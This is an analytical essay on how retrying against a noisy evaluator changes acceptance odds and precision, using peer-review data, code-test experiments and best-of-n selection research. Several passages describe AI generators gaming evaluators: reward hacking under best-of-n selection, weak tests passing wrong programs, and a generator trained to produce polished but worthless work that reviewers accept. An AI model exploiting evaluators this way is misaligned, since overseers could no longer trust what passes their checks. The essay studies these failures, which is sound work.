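Strong papers get in early, leaving a weaker group to try again. The average chance of acceptance therefore falls from 22.7% on the first attempt to 15% after one failure, 11% after two, and about 4% after nine. As a result, 62% of papers get in within ten attempts, compared with 92% if every paper had a 22.7% chance each time.

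A particular paper's chance of acceptance doesn't fall with each attempt, though. A median paper still has a 13% chance on its tenth attempt. Its earlier rejections are evidence about its quality only to someone who doesn't already know how good it is.

Real authors are unlikely to be equally persistent with weak and strong papers. Arbuzov and colleagues found that authors withdrew 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth of papers at ICLR 2025 and only 0.5% of the highest-scoring tenth. Some of the withdrawn papers will have gone to other venues, but if people with weak papers give up sooner, less below-median work gets in than the table suggests. There is less reason to give up when each attempt by a generator costs almost nothing.

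### How much the result depends on agreement

The odds are very sensitive to r, especially for weak work. The next table gives the chance of at least one acceptance in ten attempts. The bar stays at 0.748, so a single panel accepts 22.7% of all work whatever the value of r.

| Agreement between panels (r) | Median | 25th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87% | 61% | 35% |
| 0.42 | 83% | 46% | 18% |
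| 0.56 (fitted value) | 75% | 26% | 4.9% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 1.3% | 0.01% |

Two individual NeurIPS reviewers agree at roughly r = 0.3, so 0.3 is a better guide than 0.56 when a different person judges each attempt alone. Reaching 0.8 by averaging such reviewers' scores would take a panel of nine or ten. After ten attempts, work at the 25th percentile has a 61% chance of acceptance with single reviewers and a 1.3% chance with panels of that size.

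The more recent value, 0.42, is Arbuzov and colleagues' estimate for two panels of three reviewers at ICLR 2027, based on ratings from early in the discussion period. They also estimate that the correlation between two individual reviewers' first-round judgements fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. They found no trend in the final ratings, which they could follow only to 2025. First-round ratings are closer to independent judgements, but they leave out what reviewers learn from the authors' replies.

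Careless reviewing doesn't seem to explain the fall, because up to 2025 reviewers of the same paper differed about as much as before. Over the same period, papers' average ratings moved closer together, with fewer clear accepts. Agreement therefore depends on how much submissions vary as well as on how careful reviewers are. If many new submissions of similar quality arrived, r would fall and luck would matter more, even with the same reviewers working just as carefully.

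The NeurIPS data also leave r somewhat uncertain. Huang's 95% confidence interval for the share of papers on which the committees disagreed is 20.2% to 25.8%, which corresponds to r between about 0.66 and 0.45. Over that range, median work has a 65% to 82% chance of being accepted within ten attempts, and work at the 25th percentile has a 12% to 42% chance.

Excluding papers that authors withdrew after the first reviews lowers r to about 0.50 and raises the acceptance rate to 26.2%. At least one of ten attempts would then succeed 87% of the time for median work and 45% of the time for work at the 25th percentile. However, these percentiles are relative to the remaining papers, which are stronger as a group.

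### When the same panel sees every attempt

All these figures assume that the noise in each review is independent of the noise in earlier ones. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) makes the same assumption in its model of authors who challenge a rejection, where the journal ignores its first evaluation and draws a new one, as if it had found a second referee. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification. The assumption is reasonable when a new panel reviews the work, but much less so when the same people review it again.

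Suppose instead that one panel judges every attempt and that half the variance of its noise persists, for example because it dislikes the work's method. The other half is fresh each time. For median work, the chances of at least one acceptance are:

| Share of the noise that persists | 1 attempt | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 24% | 50% | 75% | 94% | about 100% |
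| Half | 13% | 21% | 36% | 48% | 59% | 80% |
| All | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The curve flattens because a panel that happens to like the work will probably accept one of the first few attempts. Later attempts mostly go to panels that dislike it, so they succeed only if luck outweighs that dislike. When 80% of the noise persists from one attempt to the next, the chance of at least one acceptance is 32% after ten attempts and only 50% after a hundred.

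Nobody knows the right share for human reviewers, but the 75% figure is probably too high for a generator whose attempts all go to one person.

Even a completely new panel may share some mistakes with the last one. If polished figures impress all reviewers, polish counts as part of q in the model, since q is whatever panels judge alike. In one set of simulations in *Change the Funnel*, presentation influences every full review and varies half as much as quality does. A second panel then accepts 56% of the first panel's choices, rather than about 50%. But a paper that ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% on quality alone is accepted only 66% of the time, down from 75%.

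The percentiles in the tables therefore rank work by what panels agree on. A generator that has learned to produce polished but worthless work could rank well above the 25th percentile and have much better odds of acceptance than the work's real quality would justify.

### Attempts that differ in quality

The calculation also assumes that every attempt is equally good, as when someone resubmits an unchanged paper. Generating variants that differ in quality raises the odds. If the variants are of median quality on average, and the standard deviation of their quality is half that of all submissions, the chance of acceptance per attempt rises from 13% to 16%. The chance that at least one of ten attempts is accepted then rises from 75% to 83%. For ten unrelated pieces of work drawn at random from all submissions, that chance is 92%.

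Some of this gain is harmless, because better variants are more likely to pass. Revising in response to reviews can also help. A revision that lifts median work to the 60th percentile raises its chance per attempt from 13% to 20%. Variants can also get worse, for instance if a generator submits its best ideas first, and the table would then overstate the value of later attempts.

### Bars that move and panels that remember

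Assuming a fixed bar is reasonable for an evaluator that approves anything it considers good enough, as a code reviewer might, but conferences usually have a rough limit on how many papers they accept. If everyone made ten attempts and the conference raised its bar until it again accepted 22.7% of all work, median work would have about a 6% chance over all ten attempts, less than the 13% it has today from a single attempt. The large gains in the tables go to a generator that makes many attempts when most others don't, or to everyone if the bar stays fixed.

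Even a conference with no limit on places might have to respond, because under the fitted model, letting everyone try ten times would take an average of nearly six panel reviews per paper. The increase was smaller in *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of research communities run with language models. After ten simulated years, resubmissions had raised total submissions to between 2.6 and 2.8 times the number of new ones.

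The bar can also change when authors resubmit to a different venue. Cortes and Lawrence traced 72 of the papers rejected in 2014 to AAAI and 57 to AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference, but only 15 to a later NeurIPS. A generator that can move to a venue with a lower bar will do better than the tables suggest.

The tables also assume that panels don't know about earlier attempts. A panel that knew a paper had failed nine times would have good reason to be sceptical, since only about 4% of such papers would pass the next review. If the panel took that record into account, the tenth attempt would be less likely to succeed than the first, even for a paper that had only been unlucky.

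### Why the odds for the weakest work are least certain

The normal distribution is a convenient assumption that the 2021 data can partly test. The fit uses decisions at a single acceptance rate, so its predictions for other rates can be compared with the figures Beygelzimer and colleagues reported.

| Acceptance rate | Acceptances the other committee rejected: reported | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
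| 34.4% | 43% | 41% |
| 22.7% (used for the fit) | 51% | 51% |
| 16.0% | 63% | 57% |
| 3.1% (talks and short presentations) | 89% | 76% |

The model does well when the conference is less selective but underestimates disagreement when it is more selective. At the strictest bar, it predicts that the committees would agree on about six papers, but they agreed on three. The gap could be due to chance or to how the conference chose talks. *Change the Funnel* reports that choosing them by reviewers' average scores would have produced about as much agreement as a normal model predicts. Either way, luck may help a generator facing a very selective evaluator more than the fitted model predicts.

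The model may overestimate the odds of acceptance for bad work. Arbuzov and colleagues found that their normal model was within 1% of the actual ratings at ICLR 2027 for the most common combination of ratings at the acceptance line. But 764 papers got the lowest rating from all three of their reviewers, compared with 632 in the model. Reviewers also agreed somewhat more about which papers deserved the lowest rating than about which belonged above the line. If reviewers are particularly good at recognising very bad papers, the true odds for work at the 10th percentile are lower than the table shows.

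Occasional gross errors would have the opposite effect. Suppose that one panel in a hundred barely reads the work and accepts it half the time, whatever its quality. Median work's chance of being accepted at least once in ten attempts rises only from 75% to 76%. For work at the 10th percentile, the chance per attempt rises from 0.5% to 1.0%, and the chance of at least one acceptance in a hundred attempts rises from 40% to 63%.

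The weakest papers get accepted almost entirely because of rare events, such as a panel missing every serious problem. An experiment with two reviews per paper includes too few of these events to show how often they happen. An error of half a percentage point in the chance of acceptance per attempt is too small to notice in 882 papers, but for a generator that makes a hundred attempts, it becomes an error of more than 20 points in the chance of at least one acceptance.

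## When more attempts make accepted work worse, and when they do not

A generator that makes more attempts gets more good work accepted as well as more bad work. If every attempt is equally likely to be good, the share of accepted work that deserved acceptance (precision) stays the same however many attempts the generator makes. If the generator keeps attempting tasks it can't do, precision falls.

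### When extra attempts do no harm

Suppose a generator makes a new attempt at the same task each time, such as a new program to fix the same bug, and stops at the first acceptance. Let p now be the chance that one attempt is correct (rather than the chance that it passes). Then a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all:

a = Tp

s = Tp + F(1 − p)

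Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with a correct, accepted answer within n attempts is

S_n = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n)

The second factor is the simple formula again, the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one attempt. The first factor, a/s, is precision, and it doesn't depend on n. A rejection has no effect on the next attempt, so the attempt that finally passes is as likely to be correct as if it had been the first. The formula also holds if the generator makes all n attempts at once and picks an accepted one at random.

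The evaluator from the first section had T = 60% and F = 10%, and one in five of the generator's attempts was good. Its precision is 60%, and more attempts lead to these outcomes for a single task:

| Attempts | 1 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work accepted | 12% | 40% | 54% | 60% |
| Bad work accepted | 8% | 27% | 36% | 40% |
| Nothing accepted | 80% | 33% | 11% | 0% |

Precision therefore also limits the chance of success. No matter how many attempts this generator makes, its chance of getting correct work accepted will never exceed 60%.

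With more attempts, bad acceptances also become more common, but their ratio to good ones stays the same. If a bad acceptance does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a good one does good, every further attempt is worth allowing, leaving aside the cost of reviewing it. If it does more harm than that, even the first attempt isn't worth allowing.

With many attempts, a stricter evaluator is usually better. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) points out that a checker with many candidates can tolerate missing some correct ones, as long as the ones it accepts are reliably correct. Suppose the evaluator above becomes stricter, so that T falls to 40% and F to 2%. With one attempt, the chance of getting correct work accepted drops from 12% to 8%. With ten attempts, that chance is 53%, almost the same as before, while the chance of accepting bad work falls from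 36% to 11%.

Iyengar found this pattern in AI agents that fix real software issues. With one attempt per issue, requiring approval from an AI checker cut the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct fixes and no second attempt was made to replace them. The best policy was to use no checker for one attempt, a lenient checker for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

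If an evaluator never accepts bad work, F is zero and precision is always 100%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of software that checks formal mathematical proofs. A generator can send such a checker a million attempts with no risk that it accepts a false proof, as long as the formal statement means what people think it means.

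Some ordinary tests come close to this. On a set of competition programming tasks, Iyengar found that the public tests rarely accepted wrong programs. Increasing the budget per task from 4 to 256 units, where one unit covers one attempt by a small model, raised the share of tasks solved from 2.9% to 15.3%.

### Why precision falls when tasks differ in difficulty

Most generators can do some tasks and not others. Iyengar looked at 175 AI systems submitted to SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues. Twenty-six of the issues were not fixed by any system, and another 41 were each fixed by fewer than 5% of the systems.

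Suppose a generator always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half, and the evaluator has T = 80% and F = 15%. The generator retries each task until an attempt passes or none remain.

| Maximum number of attempts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks with an accepted answer | 80% | 96% | about 100% | about 100% | 100% |
| Unsolvable tasks with an accepted answer | 15% | 28% | 56% | 80% | 100% |
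| Precision | 84% | 78% | 64% | 55% | 50% |

Precision falls with more attempts because solvable tasks tend to be accepted early, leaving mostly unsolvable ones, even though the evaluator is just as accurate on the tenth attempt as on the first. The chance that a task is unsolvable is 81% after one rejection and 95% after two. As a result, 23% of the answers accepted on a third attempt are correct, and fewer than 2% of those accepted on a fifth.

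The same thing happens whenever tasks differ in difficulty and the evaluator accepts good work more often than bad, as long as T and F are the same for every task. If the evaluator couldn't tell good work from bad, its precision would stay the same, but only because it would be no better than picking at random.

Resubmitting an unchanged paper always carries this risk. Its quality is the same on every attempt, so p is either 0 or 1. This is why, in the model fitted to NeurIPS 2021, the share of below-median work among accepted papers rose with the number of attempts.

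*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using human graders. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, made up to eight attempts at each mathematics problem, and a program accepted every solution whose final answer matched the reference. The accepted solutions were grouped by how many attempts it had taken to get an acceptance. Three mathematics PhDs then read 100 solutions from each group without knowing which group they came from. They judged 28% of the solutions wrong when acceptance had come within two attempts, 35% when it had taken three or four, and 49% when it had taken five to eight.

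The program checked only final answers, so the errors were mostly in the reasoning. Only one person read each solution. With 100 solutions per group, the gap between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the gap between 28% and 49% is too large for that. Two AI judges also found more errors in the later groups, but they found less than half as many as the mathematicians did.

### Experiments with code

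Stroebl and colleagues measured the precision ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests that a program has to pass. Newer versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests for the same tasks. The researchers used the original tests as the evaluator and the extended tests as the truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false acceptance. After dropping tasks with faulty or contradictory tests, they had 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task.

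Models that succeeded less often on a single attempt also had lower precision, meaning that a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. For many of the weaker models, precision was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so they couldn't have matched that accuracy even with unlimited attempts.

Most of this came from tasks with poor tests. In one task, a program had to pick out the positive numbers in a list. One solution turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests used only whole numbers.

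Stroebl and colleagues then worked out how many attempts to allow if false acceptances are penalized. A correct program earned 1 point, a false acceptance lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. The attempts carried no penalty. When a false acceptance lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts at all.

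The best number of attempts varied a lot between models when the cost was low. False acceptances rose quickly with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't find a reason for the difference.

They explain the general pattern by differences in task difficulty. In their simplified description of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time, while the rest are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Precision is then 84% for one attempt and falls to 72% for unlimited attempts. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit is two attempts.

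Iyengar repeated the comparison with 17 models on HumanEval+ and 10 on MBPP+, but measured F, the chance that a wrong program passes. On HumanEval+, F rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

This is consistent with the finding that weak models have lower precision. A weak model's wrong programs are usually too bad to pass, but it writes so many of them that they still make up a larger share of what passes than a strong model's do. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and the tests never reject a correct program. With the measured values of F, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

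An evaluator's false acceptance rate therefore depends on the generator as well as the evaluator. It can rise when the generator improves, even if the tests stay the same.

Iyengar found that with 16 of 19 scoring models, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. This remedy doesn't apply to pass/fail tests, which have no threshold to reset.

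Iyengar also tested how well the success formula, given a small sample, predicts results for many attempts. With real tests on competition programming tasks, the formula's average error was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a standard curve that assumes steady growth. The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, which may not hold when a model keeps producing near-copies of the same answer.

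### Picking the candidate with the highest score

In best-of-n selection, more candidates can raise the quality of the result. The model of panel scores from the previous section, with r = 0.56, gives these averages for the winner, in standard deviations above the mean:

| Number of candidates | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Winner's true quality | 0.42 | 1.15 | 1.88 | 2.43 |
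| Score from a new panel | 0.32 | 0.86 | 1.40 | 1.82 |

The highest-scoring of ten candidates is much better than an average candidate, but not as good as its score suggests. A new panel would on average give it a lead of only 0.86 over the average candidate, so the other 0.68 of its original lead was luck. With more candidates, both the winner's true quality and the luck in its score increase.

The gains also shrink as the number of candidates grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 ln n) for the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. In the table, going from 10 to 100 candidates adds 0.73 to the winner's quality, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.55 and requires ten times as many new candidates.

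Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. They called this the optimizer's curse. It happens because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high, so the chosen option's error tends to be positive.

In an example quoted in the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each option's value has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, and all of that is error.

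The optimizer's curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the highest estimate then usually belongs to the best option. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. The original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

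Auctions have a similar problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In other experiments it cites, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards the average, with noisier estimates adjusted more. In the model above, this multiplies scores by 0.56, so the winner's 1.54 becomes 0.86. If all the scores are equally noisy, the same candidate still wins, but we expect less of it. If one person reviewed some candidates and four people reviewed others, the adjustment can change the winner, because a high score from one person is weaker evidence than a high average from four.

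The winner's curse also affects an evaluator that only accepts or rejects. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by one unit, where the measurement of its effect has a standard deviation of one unit. An evaluator that accepts anything that appears to help will accept this change about 16% of the time. When accepted, the change appears to help by about half a unit on average.

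### When the highest score is mostly error

When reviewers' errors are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that a very high score almost always requires real quality as well as luck. Extreme errors are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, so the most likely explanation for an extreme score may be a single huge error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the sum of true value and an independent error, and examines how the average true value of work scoring above a bar changes as the bar rises. If the error is light-tailed, like a normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit, this average rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the average eventually falls back to that of unselected work. The paper calls this fall catastrophic Goodhart,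 after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

A small change to the r = 0.56 model has a similar effect. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand gets an error so large that it beats all the others, whatever its quality. The winner's average quality then falls from 1.15 to 1.14 with 10 candidates, from 1.88 to 1.70 with 100, and from 2.43 to 0.89 with 1,000. With 10,000 candidates, the winner is on average no better than a candidate picked at random.

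If an evaluator misjudges only the top-scoring 0.1% of candidates, the error has little effect until the number of candidates approaches 1,000. A trial with 100 candidates would therefore suggest that choosing from more is always better. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whether or Where?* and recommend never assuming that quality will keep rising beyond the largest number of candidates tested.

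They also show that selection can do worse than chance when errors are normally distributed but larger for bad work. Bad candidates' scores are then the most spread out, so most of the extreme scores belong to bad candidates. In one of their simulations, quality fell as the number of candidates grew, even though the evaluator had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

These failures seem to be uncommon with real AI checkers. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. However, their positive result requires the errors to be independent of true value, and they warn that this probably isn't the case.

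Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 candidates per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of candidates were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. With one model, accuracy peaked at two candidates and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, accuracy fell as soon as a second candidate was added, and was down by between 8 and 17 points at 32.

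*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both patterns among the four possible when selection gets stronger. Quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a related problem in robots that choose among possible actions. The more candidates the robots had, the more often they chose actions whose scores were too high. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, helped only modestly.

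A checker can also be good at picking correct answers in one subject and poor at it in another. Iyengar tested a score that combines many AI checkers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for an answer that a single AI judge had accepted.

### What carries over to human reviewers

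A test suite normally gives the same program the same result every time, so the generators in the code experiments had to write different programs to get past it. Human reviewers can also judge the same work differently from one review to the next, so in this respect the experiments understate how vulnerable people are.

The precision calculation applies to human reviewers too, because it depends only on T, F and the mix of tasks. But the values of T and F for tests are weak evidence of the values for human reviewers, which the NeurIPS experiments didn't measure.

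It is also unclear whether F rises for human reviewers as generators improve, as it did for tests. Reviewers can raise their standards, but only if they notice that bad work has become more convincing. Training a generator on human approval could make that harder to notice.

Heavy-tailed errors probably matter less in ordinary human approval than when people choose a few winners from a large pool. A reviewer who approves anything above a bar gives no extra reward for an extreme score, and most rating scales have a maximum. Heavy-tailed errors are another possible reason why the NeurIPS committees agreed on fewer talks and short presentations than the normal model predicted.

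Selection can do worse than chance when people's errors are larger for bad work, but evidence conflicts on whether they are. Grant reviewers' scores differed more for poor applications, while ICLR reviewers agreed somewhat more about the worst papers.

People can also notice things that tests ignore. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that wrongly passed the tests were less readable than correct ones. For example, they followed naming rules and line-length limits less closely. A careful reader could treat untidy code as a warning sign, at least until generators write wrong programs as neatly as correct ones.

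## What models predict when submitting costs almost nothing

The odds of acceptance matter only for work that people submit, and submitting has usually taken enough effort or money that they held back their weakest work. When submitting takes almost no effort or money, the evaluator has to screen out that work too.

### How cost keeps weak work back

Adda and Ottaviani (2024), in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, modelled this decision for research grants. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, adapted the model to journals. An author submits a paper if the expected gain is larger than the cost:

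p × v > c, or equivalently p > c/v

Here p is the chance of acceptance, v is how much more acceptance is worth than the author's next best option, and c is the cost of submitting, including any delay. Only the ratio c/v matters. c can be large. Adda and Ottaviani cite a survey in which astronomers and psychologists spent an average of 116 hours preparing a grant application.

The model fitted to NeurIPS 2021 gives a rough idea of how many papers this rule holds back. If submitting costs a fifth of what acceptance is worth, only papers above the 60th percentile are worth submitting. The cutoff falls to the 45th percentile when the cost is a tenth of that value, to the 14th at a hundredth, and to the 4th at a thousandth.

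Those figures assume a fixed bar, but a journal with limited places would raise its bar as more papers arrived. Suppose it has room for a fifth of all papers, and authors know exactly how good their papers are. The next table gives quality in standard deviations above the average paper. It compares reviewers whose errors have the same standard deviation as quality with reviewers whose errors are twice as large.

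| Cost of submitting, as a share of the value of acceptance | Papers submitted (error 1) | Average quality accepted (error 1) | Papers submitted (error 2) | Average quality accepted (error 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 1.15 | 57% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 69% | 1.03 | 92% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 87% | 1.00 | about 100% | 0.63 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% | 0.63 |

A perfect evaluator would pick papers with an average quality of 1.40. When submitting is free, the more accurate reviewers pick papers averaging 0.99, and a submission cost of 20% raises that to 1.15. For the noisier reviewers, the same cost raises the average from 0.63 to 0.90. Authors' restraint therefore helps more when reviewers are less reliable, but most of the benefit is gone by the time the cost falls to 5%.

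When submitting is free, reviewers still do some sorting, so quality doesn't collapse. But with the more accurate reviewers, the journal has to review more than twice as many papers as it would if submitting had a cost, and the result is worse.

The example's assumption that authors judge their own work perfectly is generous. Bergstrom and Gross find that a journal gains from strict self-selection when authors are well informed, but does better when more authors submit and let reviewers decide if the reviewers are the better judges.

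### Why noisier review draws more submissions

Adda and Ottaviani prove that when the number of places is fixed, noisier review leads more people to submit. The weakest author who still submits has an acceptance chance of c/v. Suppose review becomes noisier and the journal adjusts its bar to keep this author's chance the same. Acceptance now depends less on quality, so everyone with a better paper has a lower chance. The journal therefore accepts too few papers to fill its places and has to lower the bar. That raises the weakest author's chance above c/v, so authors with slightly worse papers start submitting too.

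In the table, with the submission cost held at 20%, doubling the reviewers' error raises the share of papers submitted from 44% to 57%. The acceptance rate falls from 46% to 35%, so the journal looks more selective even though it publishes worse papers.

If the bar for acceptance stays fixed, the effect of noisier reviews on submissions depends on the cost of submitting. Noise raises the chance of acceptance for papers below the bar and lowers it for papers above. When submitting costs more than half of what acceptance is worth, only authors with papers above the bar submit, and more noise deters some of them. When it costs less than that, the undecided authors have papers below the bar, so more noise encourages them to submit.

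Accepting a fixed share of submissions makes the problem worse. If a venue always accepts 25%, a thousand extra bad papers create 250 extra places. The rule would also fail if reviewers never made mistakes, because the weakest three quarters of authors would know they had no chance and stay away. The venue would then accept only a quarter of the rest, and so on until nobody submitted. Adda and Ottaviani call this the paradox of relative evaluation.

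They tested the link between noisy reviewing and applications with data from the European Research Council, which funds research across the EU. Until 2014, the council set separate budgets for life sciences, physical sciences, and social sciences and humanities. Within each domain, it divided the money among panels in proportion to the applications they received. A reform then made all 25 panels compete for the same money. The model predicts that panels with noisier reviewing than their new competitors will attract more applications and funding.

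Review scores for the European panels weren't available, so Adda and Ottaviani measured disagreement in 40,156 grades from Norway's research council and used the text of the Norwegian applications to match them to the European panels. Reviewers agreed most in fields such as mathematics and least in cultural studies and history. Panels with one standard deviation more noise had 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations more applications, measured by the funding requested. After the reform, funding rose by 60% for the social sciences and humanities and fell by 20% for the life sciences.

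This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain because the noise measure comes from another funder and the new budget rule rewarded panels for attracting applications. Applying also took a lot of effort throughout, so the data can't show what happens when it takes almost none.

Applicants do respond to better odds in other settings. Adda and Ottaviani describe how the 2009 US stimulus bill added almost $9 billion to medical research grants. Applications to the newly announced competitions rose so much that the success rate fell.

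### When the loop settles and when it could run away

Bergstrom and Gross add a second link by assuming, without deriving it, that more submissions make review noisier. They reason that editors ask their most accurate reviewers first, so when submissions increase, editors must either give those reviewers more work or invite less accurate ones. Noisier review in turn brings in more papers, so the two links form a loop.

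*A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes a simulation with a similar turning point. Journal quality rose with the number of submissions up to a saturation level, beyond which more submissions lowered it.

Evidence from NeurIPS gives the second link little support, since its committees agreed about as well in 2021 as in 2014 even though submissions had grown. The conference also recruited many more reviewers over that period, so the link may depend on whether the supply of reviewers keeps up with submissions. Early agreement among ICLR reviewers has fallen, but apparently not because of careless reviewing.

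Whether the loop settles depends on how many more submissions each extra paper brings in. Suppose an outside change brings in 100 extra papers, and the noise they cause brings in another 50. Those 50 bring in 25 more, and so on, so the total increase levels off at 200. If every 100 extra papers brought in 100 or more, the increase would continue until every author submitted every paper.

In the preprint, Bergstrom and Gross (2025) acknowledge that such a runaway is possible in principle but consider it unlikely under reasonable settings. They also told the University of Washington's news service that they don't expect peer review to collapse suddenly, and that the feedback loop can also improve review. More accurate review discourages submissions that are unlikely to be accepted, which leaves reviewers more time for each paper.

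Even a loop that settles can prolong a temporary surge in submissions. After the surge, review is still noisier than usual, so submissions return to normal only gradually. Bergstrom and Gross suggest this may be why changes in reviewers' behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic have been slow to fade.

Editors can slow the loop by rejecting weak papers without sending them to reviewers. In Bergstrom and Gross's examples, this benefits authors, readers and reviewers when there is only one journal. Journals that share reviewers have less reason to do it, because each journal gets the full benefit of an extra review but shares the burden on reviewers with the other journals.

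Having more journals also gives authors more attempts. In one numerical example, replacing one elite journal with several that had the same total number of places improved the published papers, because the journals had to raise their standards. Fewer authors submitted at all, but those who did submitted so many times that reviewers had more work overall. Their workload grew more when review was noisy, because authors then learned less from a rejection about whether to give up.

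### Resubmitting until accepted

Authors who know how good their work is keep resubmitting it if the first attempt was worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues calculate when the first attempt is worthwhile. In their model, publishing in a less selective venue is certain and worth 1, and acceptance at the prestigious conference is worth V. Each round of waiting multiplies the value of any later success by η, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. This delay is the only penalty for rejection.

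If p is the chance of acceptance per attempt, the expected value W of persisting is

W = pV + (1 − p)ηW

The author either succeeds now or faces the same situation one round later. Solving for W gives pV / (1 − η(1 − p)), which is greater than 1 when

p > 1/A, where A = (V − η)/(1 − η)

The de facto threshold is the quality at which p equals 1/A. Authors never submit work below it. The resubmission gap is the distance between this threshold and the bar reviewers apply.

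The table assumes V = 2, meaning that acceptance is worth twice as much as the safe option. In the model fitted to NeurIPS 2021, the reviewers' bar is at the 84th percentile, where a paper has an even chance of acceptance. The table shows how far below that bar a paper can be and still be worth submitting. The last column also assumes that the conference raises its bar until only the best 23% of papers are worth submitting.

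| Patience (η) | Chance per attempt needed to persist | Weakest work worth submitting at the current bar | Resubmission gap, in standard deviations of quality | Average attempts per accepted paper after the bar rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 43rd percentile | 1.2 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 14th percentile | 2.1 | 36 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 4th percentile | 2.7 | about 290 |

When the noise is the same at every level of quality, the gap is the same wherever a conference sets its bar, so the conference can offset the gap by raising its bar by that amount. Every paper that authors still submit then gets in eventually, even though reviewers reject most of them in each round. Zhang and colleagues call this the resubmission paradox.

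Bergstrom and Gross reach the same result for well-informed authors with unlimited attempts. Only the best papers are submitted, and reviewers serve only to make rejection likely enough that no one submits the others.

With η = 0.9, that protection requires little extra reviewing. The conference needs about 5 panel reviews per accepted paper, compared with 4.4 when it reviews every paper once and accepts 22.7%. With η = 0.99, it needs 36, and 97% of reviews end in rejection. The weakest papers above the threshold use most of the reviews because they need the most attempts.

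The result relies on authors knowing exactly how good their work is. When Zhang and colleagues simulated less certain authors, the conference got a significantly worse trade-off between quality and reviewing workload.

Noisier review also widens the gap. Zhang and colleagues estimated the distribution of review scores from ICLR 2020 and calculated how far above the de facto threshold the bar had to be to keep out substandard papers. This gap was 0.17 on their quality scale, and it rose to 0.30 when each score had a 50% chance of being random. The parameters came from real data, but authors' behaviour came from the model, so the result doesn't test whether people resubmit as the model predicts.

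### When a test deters bad proposals

The same reasoning applies to someone who knows that their work is bad. Their chance of acceptance is the false acceptance rate, F, so they gain by submitting if F × v > c. A test deters them only if

F < c/v

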